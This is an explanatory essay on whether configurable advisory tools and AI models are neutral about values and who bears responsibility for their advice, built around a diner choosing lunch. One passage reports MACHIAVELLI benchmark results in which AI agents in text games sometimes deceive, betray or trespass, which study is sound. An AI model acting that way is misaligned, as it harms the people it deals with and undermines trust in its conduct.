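# Value neutrality of advisory tools and who is responsible for their advice

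## What is an advisory tool, and what would make it neutral about values?

An advisory tool is a system that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. Doctors consult such tools about treatments, savers consult them about investments, and many people now ask AI models everyday practical questions. The best option depends on what the person wants or thinks right as well as on the facts, so many tools let users enter their own values. Researchers in philosophy, computer science and law disagree about whether this makes the tool a neutral instrument, like a calculator, and the user responsible for its advice.

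O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe a diner called Flora, whose friends are arguing about climate change, animal welfare and diet when the waiter comes for her order. The menu has locally sourced roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon, and a vegan quinoa dish. Flora cares about animals and the environment, but she does not know whether fish feel pain, how the chickens lived, or which dish took the most resources to produce. To extend the original story, suppose she also has to watch what she spends and asks a tool on her phone which lunch best fits her concerns.

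Flora wants help working out what her values imply. A person can fall short morally through weakness of will or mistaken values, but she can also have sound values and misjudge what they imply. Flora might wrongly believe, for example, that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. O'Neill and colleagues concentrate on tools that correct this kind of misjudgment.

### From values to a recommendation

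Flora starts by telling the tool what matters to her and how much. This step is the configuration: a user, or someone acting for her, gives the tool the values it is to apply. Where she sets nothing, the tool falls back on a default. Say that she puts half of the weight on animals, three tenths on the climate and one fifth on cost. The tool then gathers facts about each dish, such as its price, an estimate of its emissions and a record of how the farm keeps its animals. It converts the facts into scores, here from 0 to 10, with a higher number for a dish that does better by the value in question. Then it combines the scores. A simple way to do that is a weighted sum:

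total = 0.5 × animals + 0.3 × climate + 0.2 × cost

The figures below are illustrative. The last column gives the totals for another diner, who puts 0.8 of the weight on cost and 0.1 on each of the other values.

| Dish | Animals | Climate | Cost | Flora's total | Thrifty diner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roast beef | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Salmon | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
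| Quinoa | 10 | 9 | 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 |

The tool recommends the quinoa to Flora and the chicken to the thrifty diner, using the same facts and the same kind of formula. Even on Flora's list, the chicken ranks above the beef, although the chicken does worst on the value she cares about most. This can happen because a weighted sum lets a low price make up for a bad life on the farm. Flora then decides what to order, and she can take the quinoa or choose the beef because she is hungry and it smells good.

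The fullest philosophical model of such a tool is the artificial moral advisor, software that gives moral advice from criteria the user enters. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, started from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who has all the non-moral facts, no personal stake and no passions. Firth's observer delivers verdicts that hold for everyone, whereas the artificial moral advisor gives conditional advice of the form "if these are your values, this option is best". It can also rank several options by how well they fit the user's values. Users can state their principles and the relative weight of each. Those who have no worked-out moral theory, which is most people, can answer questions about particular cases, and the software derives rules from the answers. Users might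 also choose a ready-made version, such as one that a Catholic expert has supplied with Catholic principles. The proposal includes moral filters, which are limits the designer sets on which values the tool accepts or which advice it gives.

Clinical decision support is software that makes recommendations about a patient's care to a health professional. Values often enter it as explicit settings, such as how many false alarms a hospital will accept to catch one more case of a disease. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 US law removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. Two of the tests for the exemption concern whether the software only advises. Software fails one of them if it provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive", a phrase that FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*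 (2026) finds in both the current guidance and its 2022 predecessor. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) summarizes the other as requiring that the professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, recommend a portfolio, usually after a questionnaire about the client's aims and tolerance for risk. Some also let clients avoid particular industries, such as weapons or tobacco. General AI assistants advise on many more subjects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants as agents with a natural-language interface that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. An assistant that orders Flora's lunch does more than advise, but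 one that only suggests a dish is an advisory tool. Its configuration may be a single written instruction, such as "I care most about animals, then the climate, then the price."

A tool can also infer a user's values from behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues list several sources, including the user's past choices, the choices of similar people, and the user's reactions to earlier recommendations. This method would work poorly for Flora, who usually orders whatever sounds most appetising. A tool that relied on her old receipts would infer her tastes rather than the values she would defend to her friends.

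Each recommendation involves several parties. The designer is the person or firm that builds or trains the tool and decides what anyone can configure. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, offers someone else's tool to users and may set part of the configuration. The user configures the tool or receives its advice. At Flora's table one person does both, but in a hospital the clinician may choose the settings while the result affects the patient.

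### Neutral in what sense?

A value judgment is a claim about what is good or bad, or what ought or ought not to be. A tool has neutral content if it contains no value judgment of its own. It gives neutral treatment if it serves every set of user values equally well. It has a neutral effect if using it makes no set of values more likely to prevail.

The contrast between treatment and effect comes from political philosophy. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, writes about states rather than tools. A state could be neutral in its intentions, in its policies, or in the effects of those policies. Neutrality of effects is too strict, since even basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to survive. Neutrality of intentions is too lax. A government might establish the majority's church only to strengthen the state's authority, with no opinion about which religion is true,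 and most people would still call that favouritism. Patten therefore asks whether the policy itself accommodates rival ways of life equally. If a town opens a field to any team sport, softball players and cricketers have the same right to use it. The town has treated them equally even if there are too few cricketers for a game.

The church example is also a reason to leave the designer's intentions out of the definitions above. A designer who means no harm to anyone's values can still build a tool that serves some of those values badly.

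Each kind of neutrality can occur without the others. Suppose a lunch tool copies every figure the restaurant's suppliers publish and sorts the dishes by whichever figure the user picks. The suppliers publish prices and emissions but nothing about animals. If we assume that copying the figures involves no value judgment, the tool's content is neutral. But it gives useful advice to diners who care about the climate and none to those who care about animals. If people follow the tool, orders will shift from beef to chicken, whatever kind of farm the chicken came from.

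If the tool's designer believes that every outlook deserves equally good service, and pays for data on animal welfare as reliable as the data on price, the tool treats those outlooks neutrally. Its content is still not neutral, because the designer's belief is a value judgment and it determined what the tool contains. Its effect is not neutral either. Thrifty diners could always read the prices on the menu, whereas diners who cared about animals had been guessing, so the tool will change more orders to benefit animals than to save money.

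A tool can have a neutral effect even if its content and treatment are both partisan. Suppose a tool in an office canteen always lists the vegan dish first, whatever its users enter, under a notice that eating meat is wrong. If the staff keep ordering what they ordered before, no set of values gains or loses from the tool.

Judging whether a tool treats users equally requires a measure of how well it serves each of them, and research on the politics of AI models offers some possible measures. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Two of these conflict for a tool like Flora's. Under "uniform neutrality", a model gives nearly the same answer to a question whatever information it has about the user. Under "reflective neutrality",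 each user gets a model that shares her leanings. Fisher and colleagues rate uniform neutrality well for fairness and badly for user agency, and reflective neutrality the other way round. A strictly uniform tool would recommend the same lunch to Flora and to a cattle farmer, which would defeat the purpose of configuring it. Neutral treatment by a configurable tool therefore has to mean equally good advice, not identical advice. Uniformity still makes sense for facts, such as the estimate of the beef's emissions, which should be the same for every user.

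Neutrality can also be measured by what people think of the answers. This has some practical urgency because in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that a neutral answer to a contested question maximises approval across the opposing groups while keeping it balanced between them. The study compared three kinds of answers from five leading models: their default answers, answers written from one side, and answers with a short paragraph for each side. People who disagreed strongly about an issue often agreed about which answers were good. That is encouraging for efforts to measure equal treatment, but approval is an imperfect sign of good service, because Flora might approve of advice that rests on a wrong figure for the salmon.

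### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the quinoa has run out. The tool would recommend the salmon if its data were correct, but its records still list the chicken's farm as free-range, although the farm stopped being free-range two years ago. The chicken's score for animals is therefore 7 instead of 1, which raises its total to 6.7. The tool recommends the chicken, and Flora orders it. Who is responsible for her eating a factory-farmed bird?

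The question has more than one meaning. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four kinds of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One is causal responsibility, which means being a cause, though not necessarily the only or most important one. By their test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The outdated record, Flora's order and the shortage of quinoa all meet this test, but that does not settle whether anyone was at fault.

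Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or praise for something that has happened. Porter and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. If a person voluntarily brought about an event, others can reasonably ask for her reasons. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something is done or prevented, and it usually comes with a role. Keeping the farm records up to date is one example, and someone can have this duty before anything goes wrong. The person who holds the duty must also be realistically able to carry it out.

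Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair harm. Flora's dismay about the chicken is unlikely to make anyone liable, but an allergic reaction to an ingredient missing from the tool's records might. Someone can be liable without being to blame, because some legal rules impose liability without fault.

Porter and colleagues hold that the tool itself cannot be blamed or held liable. In their view, AI systems are not moral agents, since they cannot choose not to act as they do, and no legal system treats them as persons. Any blame therefore has to fall on people and institutions.

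Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. In its example, John presses a button on the wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be to blame, because he controlled his hand but did not know what he was doing with it. This excuse is weaker if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he had thrown away the instructions without reading them. Philosophers disagree about how much he would have to know to be blameworthy. The candidates include what he was doing, that it was wrong, what its consequences might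 be, and that he could have done something else.

Advice tends to divide control and knowledge between different people. Flora chose her lunch without knowing that the record was outdated, which the designer knew or could have found out. The same division occurs in court, where the stakes are higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that judges in several American states have consulted scores for the risk of reoffending without fully understanding how the software arrived at them.

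Responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine rather than an advisory tool, which gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the analysts who studied the case found it hard to blame any single person. People were still responsible, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

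Flora's lunch raises three questions. Can an advisory tool be neutral, in any of these senses, before anyone has configured it? What happens to that neutrality once the tool has a user's values, and why? How should designers and users divide responsibility for the resulting advice?

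## What is the case for calling a tool neutral until someone configures it?

Before Flora enters anything, the tool on her phone consists of a formula, data about dishes and blank spaces for her weights, so it seems to contain no values yet. Some philosophers would agree because they think no object holds values, whatever its purpose. A narrower argument, which applies only to advice, is that a tool that only works out what follows from someone else's values need not contain any of its own.

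### Pitt's value neutrality thesis

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, defends the general view in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). His value neutrality thesis is that "technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". An artefact is an object made for a purpose, such as a bridge or a gun. Pitt accepts that people often build things because of their values, but he thinks those values belong only to the people.

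Pitt's main example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses made them low so that buses could not pass underneath, which would have kept Black residents who relied on buses away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but both sides of the debate use it as a thought experiment. Pitt imagines looking at the blueprint of such a bridge and trying to point to the racism. The blueprint gives the bridge's height and other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks one of them as a value and the rest as measurements. At the bridge itself, Pitt sees bricks and stones but nothing that could be the value, and he asks what colour it would be or how much it would weigh.

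Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. An artefact embodies values in a more than trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts either embody no values or embody them only trivially.

Pitt includes the word "trivially" because he has a fallback. He holds that every human decision involves values, including the hundreds of decisions behind any product. Engineers argue over rival designs, managers decide whether to bid for the contract, and other people settle how to make and sell the result. If each decision left a value in the product, nobody could tell which values were whose, and saying that the product embodied values would add nothing. Pitt says he defends this weaker claim more seriously than the claim that artefacts contain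 no values at all. But a particular value can sometimes be identified among many. If a designer leaves animal welfare off the list of things that diners can care about, anyone can trace the effect of that choice without listing all the others.

Much also depends on how we define a value. Pitt defines it as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. A bridge cannot endorse anything, so it cannot have a value in this sense. Miller objects that this definition settles the question in advance. He prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open what can have values. Once Flora has entered her weights into her tool, they serve as a basis for ranking the dishes, so they look like values by Miller's definition. By Pitt's definition, the weights are only numbers stored on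 her phone, and Flora is the one who has values.

### Can anyone find a value in an object?

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. He argues that an object can embody a value that nobody notices, and that such values are often effective because they go unnoticed. For example, many cities have benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by don't think about the bars.

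Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller that technology can be value-laden, but finds his arguments against Pitt unconvincing. In the case of the benches, Heyndels argues that Pitt requires only that someone could identify the value, and a person who asks why the bars are there can find out. Miller also imagines a blind woman who admires great archers but cannot recognise one. Heyndels replies that she could recognise a good archer by other means, such as how he talks about archery or how long he takes to shoot, and that even if she could not, other people could.

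Miller disputes the premise that nobody can identify values from artefacts, and offers a test. An artefact may be said to embody a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The bars on the benches would pass if they had no other use. Miller adds that some values can be read directly. The design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program list autonomy and gender equity as aims, and a road sign that reads "danger" expresses a concern for safety. Heyndels thinks that Pitt could accept all this. A warning may need reflective paint, but Pitt can still say that the paint itself embodies no concern for safety and that the message exists only for the people who read it.

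Heyndels answers that Pitt looks for values among the wrong properties. Height, weight and colour describe a physical object, but an artefact also has a function, which researchers can discover by ordinary methods. Biologists know that the heart's function is to pump blood. Historians can study a planner's letters and orders, and sociologists can show that a totem pole strengthens a tribe's identity even if no member intended that. If the evidence shows that a city installed bars to keep homeless people off its benches, and that the bars mostly do so, it also shows something people can approve or condemn.

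This seems the better reply, because Pitt's test would rule out too much. Bridges plainly have functions, yet nobody can point to a bridge's function on its blueprint or say what that function weighs.

Miller also answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects preserve values for longer than people do. Moses's bridges, if Winner was right about them, kept buses out long after most Americans had turned against segregation. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled passengers, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up again. Software can be just as hard to replace. In 2016 the computers that controlled the US nuclear arsenal still dated from the 1970s and ran on 8-inch floppy disks. Organisations hesitate to replace such systems because the people who understood them have left. A programmer's choice about how a tool should rank options could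 likewise shape its advice long after she has changed her mind or left.

### Purposes and possible uses

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, in another chapter of Kroes and Verbeek, judge whether an artefact embodies a value by the purpose for which its designer made it. They argue that a sea dike embodies a value but a knife does not. A dike's function is to keep people safe from floods, and safety is worth having for its own sake. A knife's function is to cut. Cutting bread may help someone stay healthy, but health is not part of the knife's function.

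Van de Poel and Kroes argue that an artefact embodies a value when its designer made it for the sake of that value and gave it properties that can promote the value in suitable circumstances. The artefact need not succeed every time. Speed bumps embody road safety, although on a racetrack they would only make the driving more exciting. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore distinguish the value designers intend, the value the artefact embodies, and the value people realise when they use it.

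By this standard, Flora's tool looks more like the knife. Its function is to rank dishes by whatever a diner cares about, and concern for animals is no more part of that function than health is part of a knife's. A tool designed to reduce meat-eating would be more like the dike. But if the designer built Flora's tool to let people live by their own values, it might embody self-determination. That would be a value judgment, even though diners who disagree about everything else could share it.

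Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, draws on the philosopher Michael Klenk to argue that designers' intentions are a poor guide. First, they can be hard to discover. Two engineers could make physically identical objects for different reasons, and the account leaves unclear whose reasons count. Second, past intentions cannot change, but an object's uses can. Alfred Nobel, by most accounts, did not intend dynamite for killing people. Heyndels tries to meet this objection by counting later users' purposes as well as the original designer's.

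Klenk's alternative starts from affordances, a term from psychology for what an object makes it possible for someone to do. A chair affords sitting, at least to people of the right size. Klenk holds that an artefact embodies a positive value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. The artefact's value does not depend on its actual use, because a rifle, for example, makes killing easy whether or not anyone fires it.

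Nearly everything makes nearly everything possible, and even a spoon could be used to kill someone. Tollon therefore grades affordances by their force, or how strongly they invite an action, and by how much they matter to the person concerned. An assault rifle invites killing more strongly than a small handgun. Eligible private-sector employees in Britain were already free to join a pension, but participation rose by 37 percentage points when the country began to enrol them unless they opted out.

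An advisory tool can make some choices easier than others before anyone configures it. Suppose that Flora could sort the menu by price with one tap but had to answer five screens of questions before the tool would take animals into account. Both options would be open to her, but more diners would probably sort by price. The philosopher David Morrow makes a similar point in economic terms, as described in an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). For Morrow, a technology is neutral if it does harm only when its users have vicious preferences or act in ignorance. He argues that many technologies fail this standard because they change how easy or expensive it is to do things. Industrial trawlers, for example, make it cheap to catch too many fish, so crews who want only a decent living can together deplete fish stocks.

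The IEET essay questions this example because a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway seems to deserve some blame, in which case the harm does come from a human failing. The essay also notes that lower costs can favour good conduct, for instance by making it easier to monitor agreements. Neither point shows that the trawlers are neutral in effect, because if they change how much people fish, they change the outcome, whoever is to blame.

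These replies refute less than they may seem to. As Heyndels observes, Pitt holds that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample, such as a sea dike, is enough to refute him. But we can't infer from the dike whether any particular lunch tool is neutral.

### AI systems that represent values

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, think AI is a better counterexample than dikes and bridges. They start from Pitt's own definition, on which a value ranks states of affairs and motivates someone to bring about the preferred one. A bridge does neither, but an artificial agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals without constant supervision, ranks its options and acts on the ranking.

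In their view, an agent embodies honesty if it contains a model of morality that ranks honest options above dishonest ones and reliably guides its choices. Acting in line with a value is not enough. A cash machine shows customers their correct balance, as an honest agent would, but it only follows instructions and has no representation of honesty.

Swoboda and Lauwaert describe two ways to build such an agent. One adds an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgments. It scores each available action for immorality, and a bad score makes the agent less likely to choose that action. The other is "ethical prompting", in which someone instructs a language model, for example, to be altruistic and not to lie or steal. They review tests of both on MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based adventure games in which players can often advance by behaving badly. The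 agent with the artificial conscience behaved better than the same agent without it in ten categories of misconduct and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. GPT-4 with an ethical prompt did better than GPT-4 without one in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse. These systems date from 2023, but the argument depends only on such agents being possible.

An ethical prompt is a kind of configuration, since its values come from whoever writes it and a user could write a different one. The artificial conscience is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because the designers train it before any user arrives. If Flora's lunch tool ran on a model with such a conscience, it would favour some conduct over other conduct before she had chosen any settings.

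Swoboda and Lauwaert limit their claim to agents that act for themselves. When a person decides whether to act on a system's output, they argue, that person can make up for the system's moral incompetence. This is a good reason to worry more about autonomous agents, but it does not show that a tool that only advises is free of values. A model of morality would represent the same things even if it only made recommendations. An advisory tool does lack the other half of Pitt's definition, since it only ranks the dishes and Flora chooses which one to order.

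### The argument from conditional advice

In 2011, three researchers in the ethics of technology made a narrower case for neutrality, about algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for solving a problem. Their case does not depend on whether objects in general can hold values. They proposed that an algorithm contains an essential value judgment if and only if, other things being equal, designers with different value judgments would have a rational reason to build it differently or to choose another algorithm for the same problem.

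Sorting words alphabetically is a clear example of an algorithm that involves no value judgement. Any list of words has exactly one correct alphabetical order, so programmers with different moral views would have no moral reason to write the program differently.

The researchers accept that "the quinoa is the best option" is a value judgment, but they argue that an algorithm can produce a value judgment without containing any. They draw on Immanuel Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative tells people what they ought to do given some goal, as in "if you want to be rich, do not study philosophy", while a categorical imperative applies whatever their goals are. On this account, a decision aid issues only hypothetical imperatives. Its verdict on the quinoa is short for "if animals count for half, the climate for three tenths and cost for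 a fifth, the quinoa is the best option".

The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. A decision aid gives only conditional advice.
2. Which option best serves the values that a user has supplied does not depend on what the designer values.
3. So designers with different values would have no rational reason to build the aid differently.
4. An algorithm contains an essential value judgment only if such designers would have a reason to build it differently.
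5. So the algorithm in a decision aid can be free of essential value judgments.

Flora's total of 8.7 for the quinoa shows why this is plausible. The farmer may wish that she would order the beef, but a program that gave the beef 8.7 would have got the sum wrong. He might still be tempted to rig the program, but the criterion applies only to designers who are solving *the same problem*, and a program that steers diners towards beef is solving a different one.

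The strength of the argument therefore depends on how precisely the problem is described. Alphabetical order determines every detail of the answer, whereas "find the lunch that best fits these values" leaves open questions such as how to score a farm and whether a low price can make up for a bad one. The researchers' example of a value-laden algorithm is medical imaging software, whose designers must set a threshold that the facts about the image don't determine. They therefore conclude that the algorithm in a decision aid *can* be value-free. This is true of the arithmetic in Flora's tool once someone has settled the scores and the formula.

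In a footnote, the researchers qualify this for decision aids whose reasoning is deterministic but too complicated for a person to follow, perhaps because checking it would take too long. The user can then only accept or ignore the suggestion, which the researchers say makes the algorithm value-laden. They do not explain how this follows from their criterion. One plausible link is that designers can disagree about how much of a tool's reasoning its user should be able to understand. A designer who cared a great deal about this would have a reason to choose a simpler method even if it were less accurate, while a designer who cared only about accuracy would not.

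The qualification applies to a large share of current tools. Flora could check a weighted sum by hand. If she typed her three concerns into an AI model, she might get a recommendation and a sensible explanation, but she could not check the billions of calculations that produced them. The US test of whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation reflects a similar concern.

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor also gives conditional advice. In Kant's terms, it issues hypothetical imperatives, whereas Firth's ideal observer issues categorical ones. Even the ready-made Catholic version gives conditional advice, since an atheist could agree that the software had correctly worked out what Catholic principles imply. So if the argument from conditional advice succeeds for decision aids, it should also succeed for the part of the artificial moral advisor that applies the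 user's criteria. The argument cannot cover the moral filters, because a filter that rejects racist principles does so whatever the user's goals are, and designers with different values would have reason to set its limits differently.

### Why neutral content would not excuse the designer

If Pitt's argument works, it shows that every artefact has neutral content, including the finished tool with Flora's weights in it, because on his view the weights are only marks that stand for her values. The argument from conditional advice, if it works, shows that the algorithm that combines the weights and scores has neutral content, provided that a user can follow its reasoning.

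Neither of them shows that a tool treats its users neutrally. The lunch tool with no figures on animals could have neutral content and still serve Flora badly. They also don't show that a tool's effect is neutral. Pitt can deny that there is racism in the concrete of a low bridge, but a tall bus still can't get under it.

People use claims of neutrality to avoid blame. Miller cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as a technician with no concern for politics. Arms manufacturers say that they merely supply tools. Pitt has the opposite worry, that people who deny neutrality want to blame the machine for what they did with it. Both are right to object to these excuses, but neither excuse follows from the philosophical view it relies on. Heyndels thinks that artefacts can embody values and Pitt disagrees, yet both hold the people who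 make them responsible. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, Pitt blames the driver who neglected the brakes or the people who made, fitted or inspected them badly.

The researchers who proposed the criterion for essential value judgments also say, in another footnote, that designers can be morally responsible for algorithms that contain no such judgment. Their example is a fatal accident caused by a faulty algorithm. A programming mistake need not express any view about what is good. Suppose a designer's careless error made the lunch tool skip the last line of every ingredient list, and a diner with a nut allergy relied on it. The designer could not defend himself by pointing out that vegans and cattle farmers would have had no reason to write the program differently.

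## Which value judgments has the designer made before the user sets anything?

The argument from conditional advice starts from scores and a formula that someone settled before Flora picked up her phone. Even scoring a farm can require a value judgment, although how it keeps its hens is a matter of fact.

### A threshold in a heart scan

The main example offered with the criterion for essential value judgments comes from magnetic resonance scans of the heart. To diagnose several heart conditions, a doctor needs to know how much blood the heart holds at each stage of a beat. Blood appears as a lighter grey than heart muscle on the scan, so a program can estimate the volume by counting the light pixels. The simplest rule is to set a brightness threshold, T, and count pixels brighter than T as blood and darker ones as muscle.

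The exact value of T matters because real scans are noisy and the grey fades gradually from blood to muscle. Suppose six pixels in a line across the edge have brightnesses of 90, 80, 65, 55, 40 and 30. With T at 60, the program counts three as blood, and with T at 50 it counts four. The same thing happens all the way round the edge, so a higher threshold gives a lower estimate of the blood volume. This makes no difference to the diagnosis of a clearly healthy or clearly diseased heart, but it can change the diagnosis in a borderline case.

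According to the researchers, no first principle fixes T, and engineers typically choose a value that "seems reasonable". Their choice shifts the balance between false positives (false alarms), which report a disease that isn't there, and false negatives, which miss one that is. The same program might be used by doctors, who will often accept false alarms to avoid missing a serious illness, and by scientists gathering data on a population, who will usually want to avoid false alarms because later research may build on them.

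Engineers who need to separate light regions from dark ones also reuse existing components of this kind and rely on their specifications, which usually omit the errors that the component's author preferred to risk. The same component could be more prone to false alarms in one product and to misses in another, and the people who assembled the second product might not know that anyone had chosen between these errors.

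Engineers could scan objects of known size and treat as correct the value of T whose estimates best match the true volumes. This would rule out some careless choices, but some error would remain, and "best match" is ambiguous. One threshold might give the smallest average error, while another might do slightly worse on average but hardly ever underestimate the volume. To choose between them, an engineer needs a view about which errors matter more.

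### When is a probability high enough?

Decision theory has an exact rule for trading off the two errors, once someone has said how bad each of them is. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the tool flags the patient, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost, meaning the average over many such patients, is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the tool does not flag her, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging her is therefore better when

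p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. A patient with a probability of 0.3 falls between the two thresholds, so two hospitals with the same scanner and the same estimate could treat her differently without either being wrong about the facts.

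Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general formula, which also allows for the costs of correct decisions. He points out that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine, because fraud would cost it much more than a refusal. In his example, wrongly refusing a payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. A customer stranded at a petrol station might put the cost higher. The formula works with any costs, so it can't be used to decide whose costs to count.

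Anyone can also apply the rule in reverse, to calculate the relative harm of the two errors that a threshold implies. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) consider a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They doubt that many men would require a risk of 50% before having a biopsy, since that would mean treating the two errors as equally bad.

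Standard classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, use a probability threshold of 0.5. Elkan explains that their designers built them to be right as often as possible, and a program with only that goal treats every mistake as equally bad. A designer who never considers how bad each kind of mistake is has therefore still judged them equally bad. This choice can look impartial. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, which studies a program for detecting drug-resistant bacteria in wounds, calls 0.50 a "neutral" reference point, although it also explains that this threshold weights the two errors equally and is not meant as a rule for treating patients.

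*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* handles the problem more openly. It reports its model's performance at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, because a single threshold would represent only one preference. At 0.05, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 0.30 only about 2.3 times as much.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and inductive risk

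Flora's tool has a similar problem with the chicken. Suppose the farm's website and an old inspection report both suggest that it is free-range. How strong must the evidence be before the tool lists it that way? Philosophers of science call this danger inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim. How serious such an error is depends on values.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form. He was dissatisfied with the usual reasons for saying that science involves values, such as that scientists choose which problems to study or that they have human prejudices. A critic could reply that such choices come before the science starts and that prejudices only corrupt it. Rudner wanted to show that value judgments belong to the scientific method itself:

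1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

People would want very good evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Following a statistical convention, such as the 5% significance level, still involves a value judgment about how much evidence is enough, because the convention sets how much risk of error to accept.

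Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson. If accepting a hypothesis means weighing the consequences of a mistake, he argued, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because the consequences depend on what people do with them. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child, and a vet wants to know whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the answer will be wrong for one of them. The strictest standard would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let the physician and the vet each decide.

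Jeffrey was writing about scientists, but a configurable tool is meant to divide the labour in the same way. The designer supplies the facts, with their probabilities, and the user supplies the values. The researchers who discussed the heart scan similarly suggest in a footnote that a program becomes less value-laden if it can detect borderline cases and report how reliable its conclusion is. Flora's tool could likewise show her that the farm is 80% likely to be free-range.

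Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis its probability, and it does not look much like scientific practice, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his view, but he did not think they could save Rudner's first premise.

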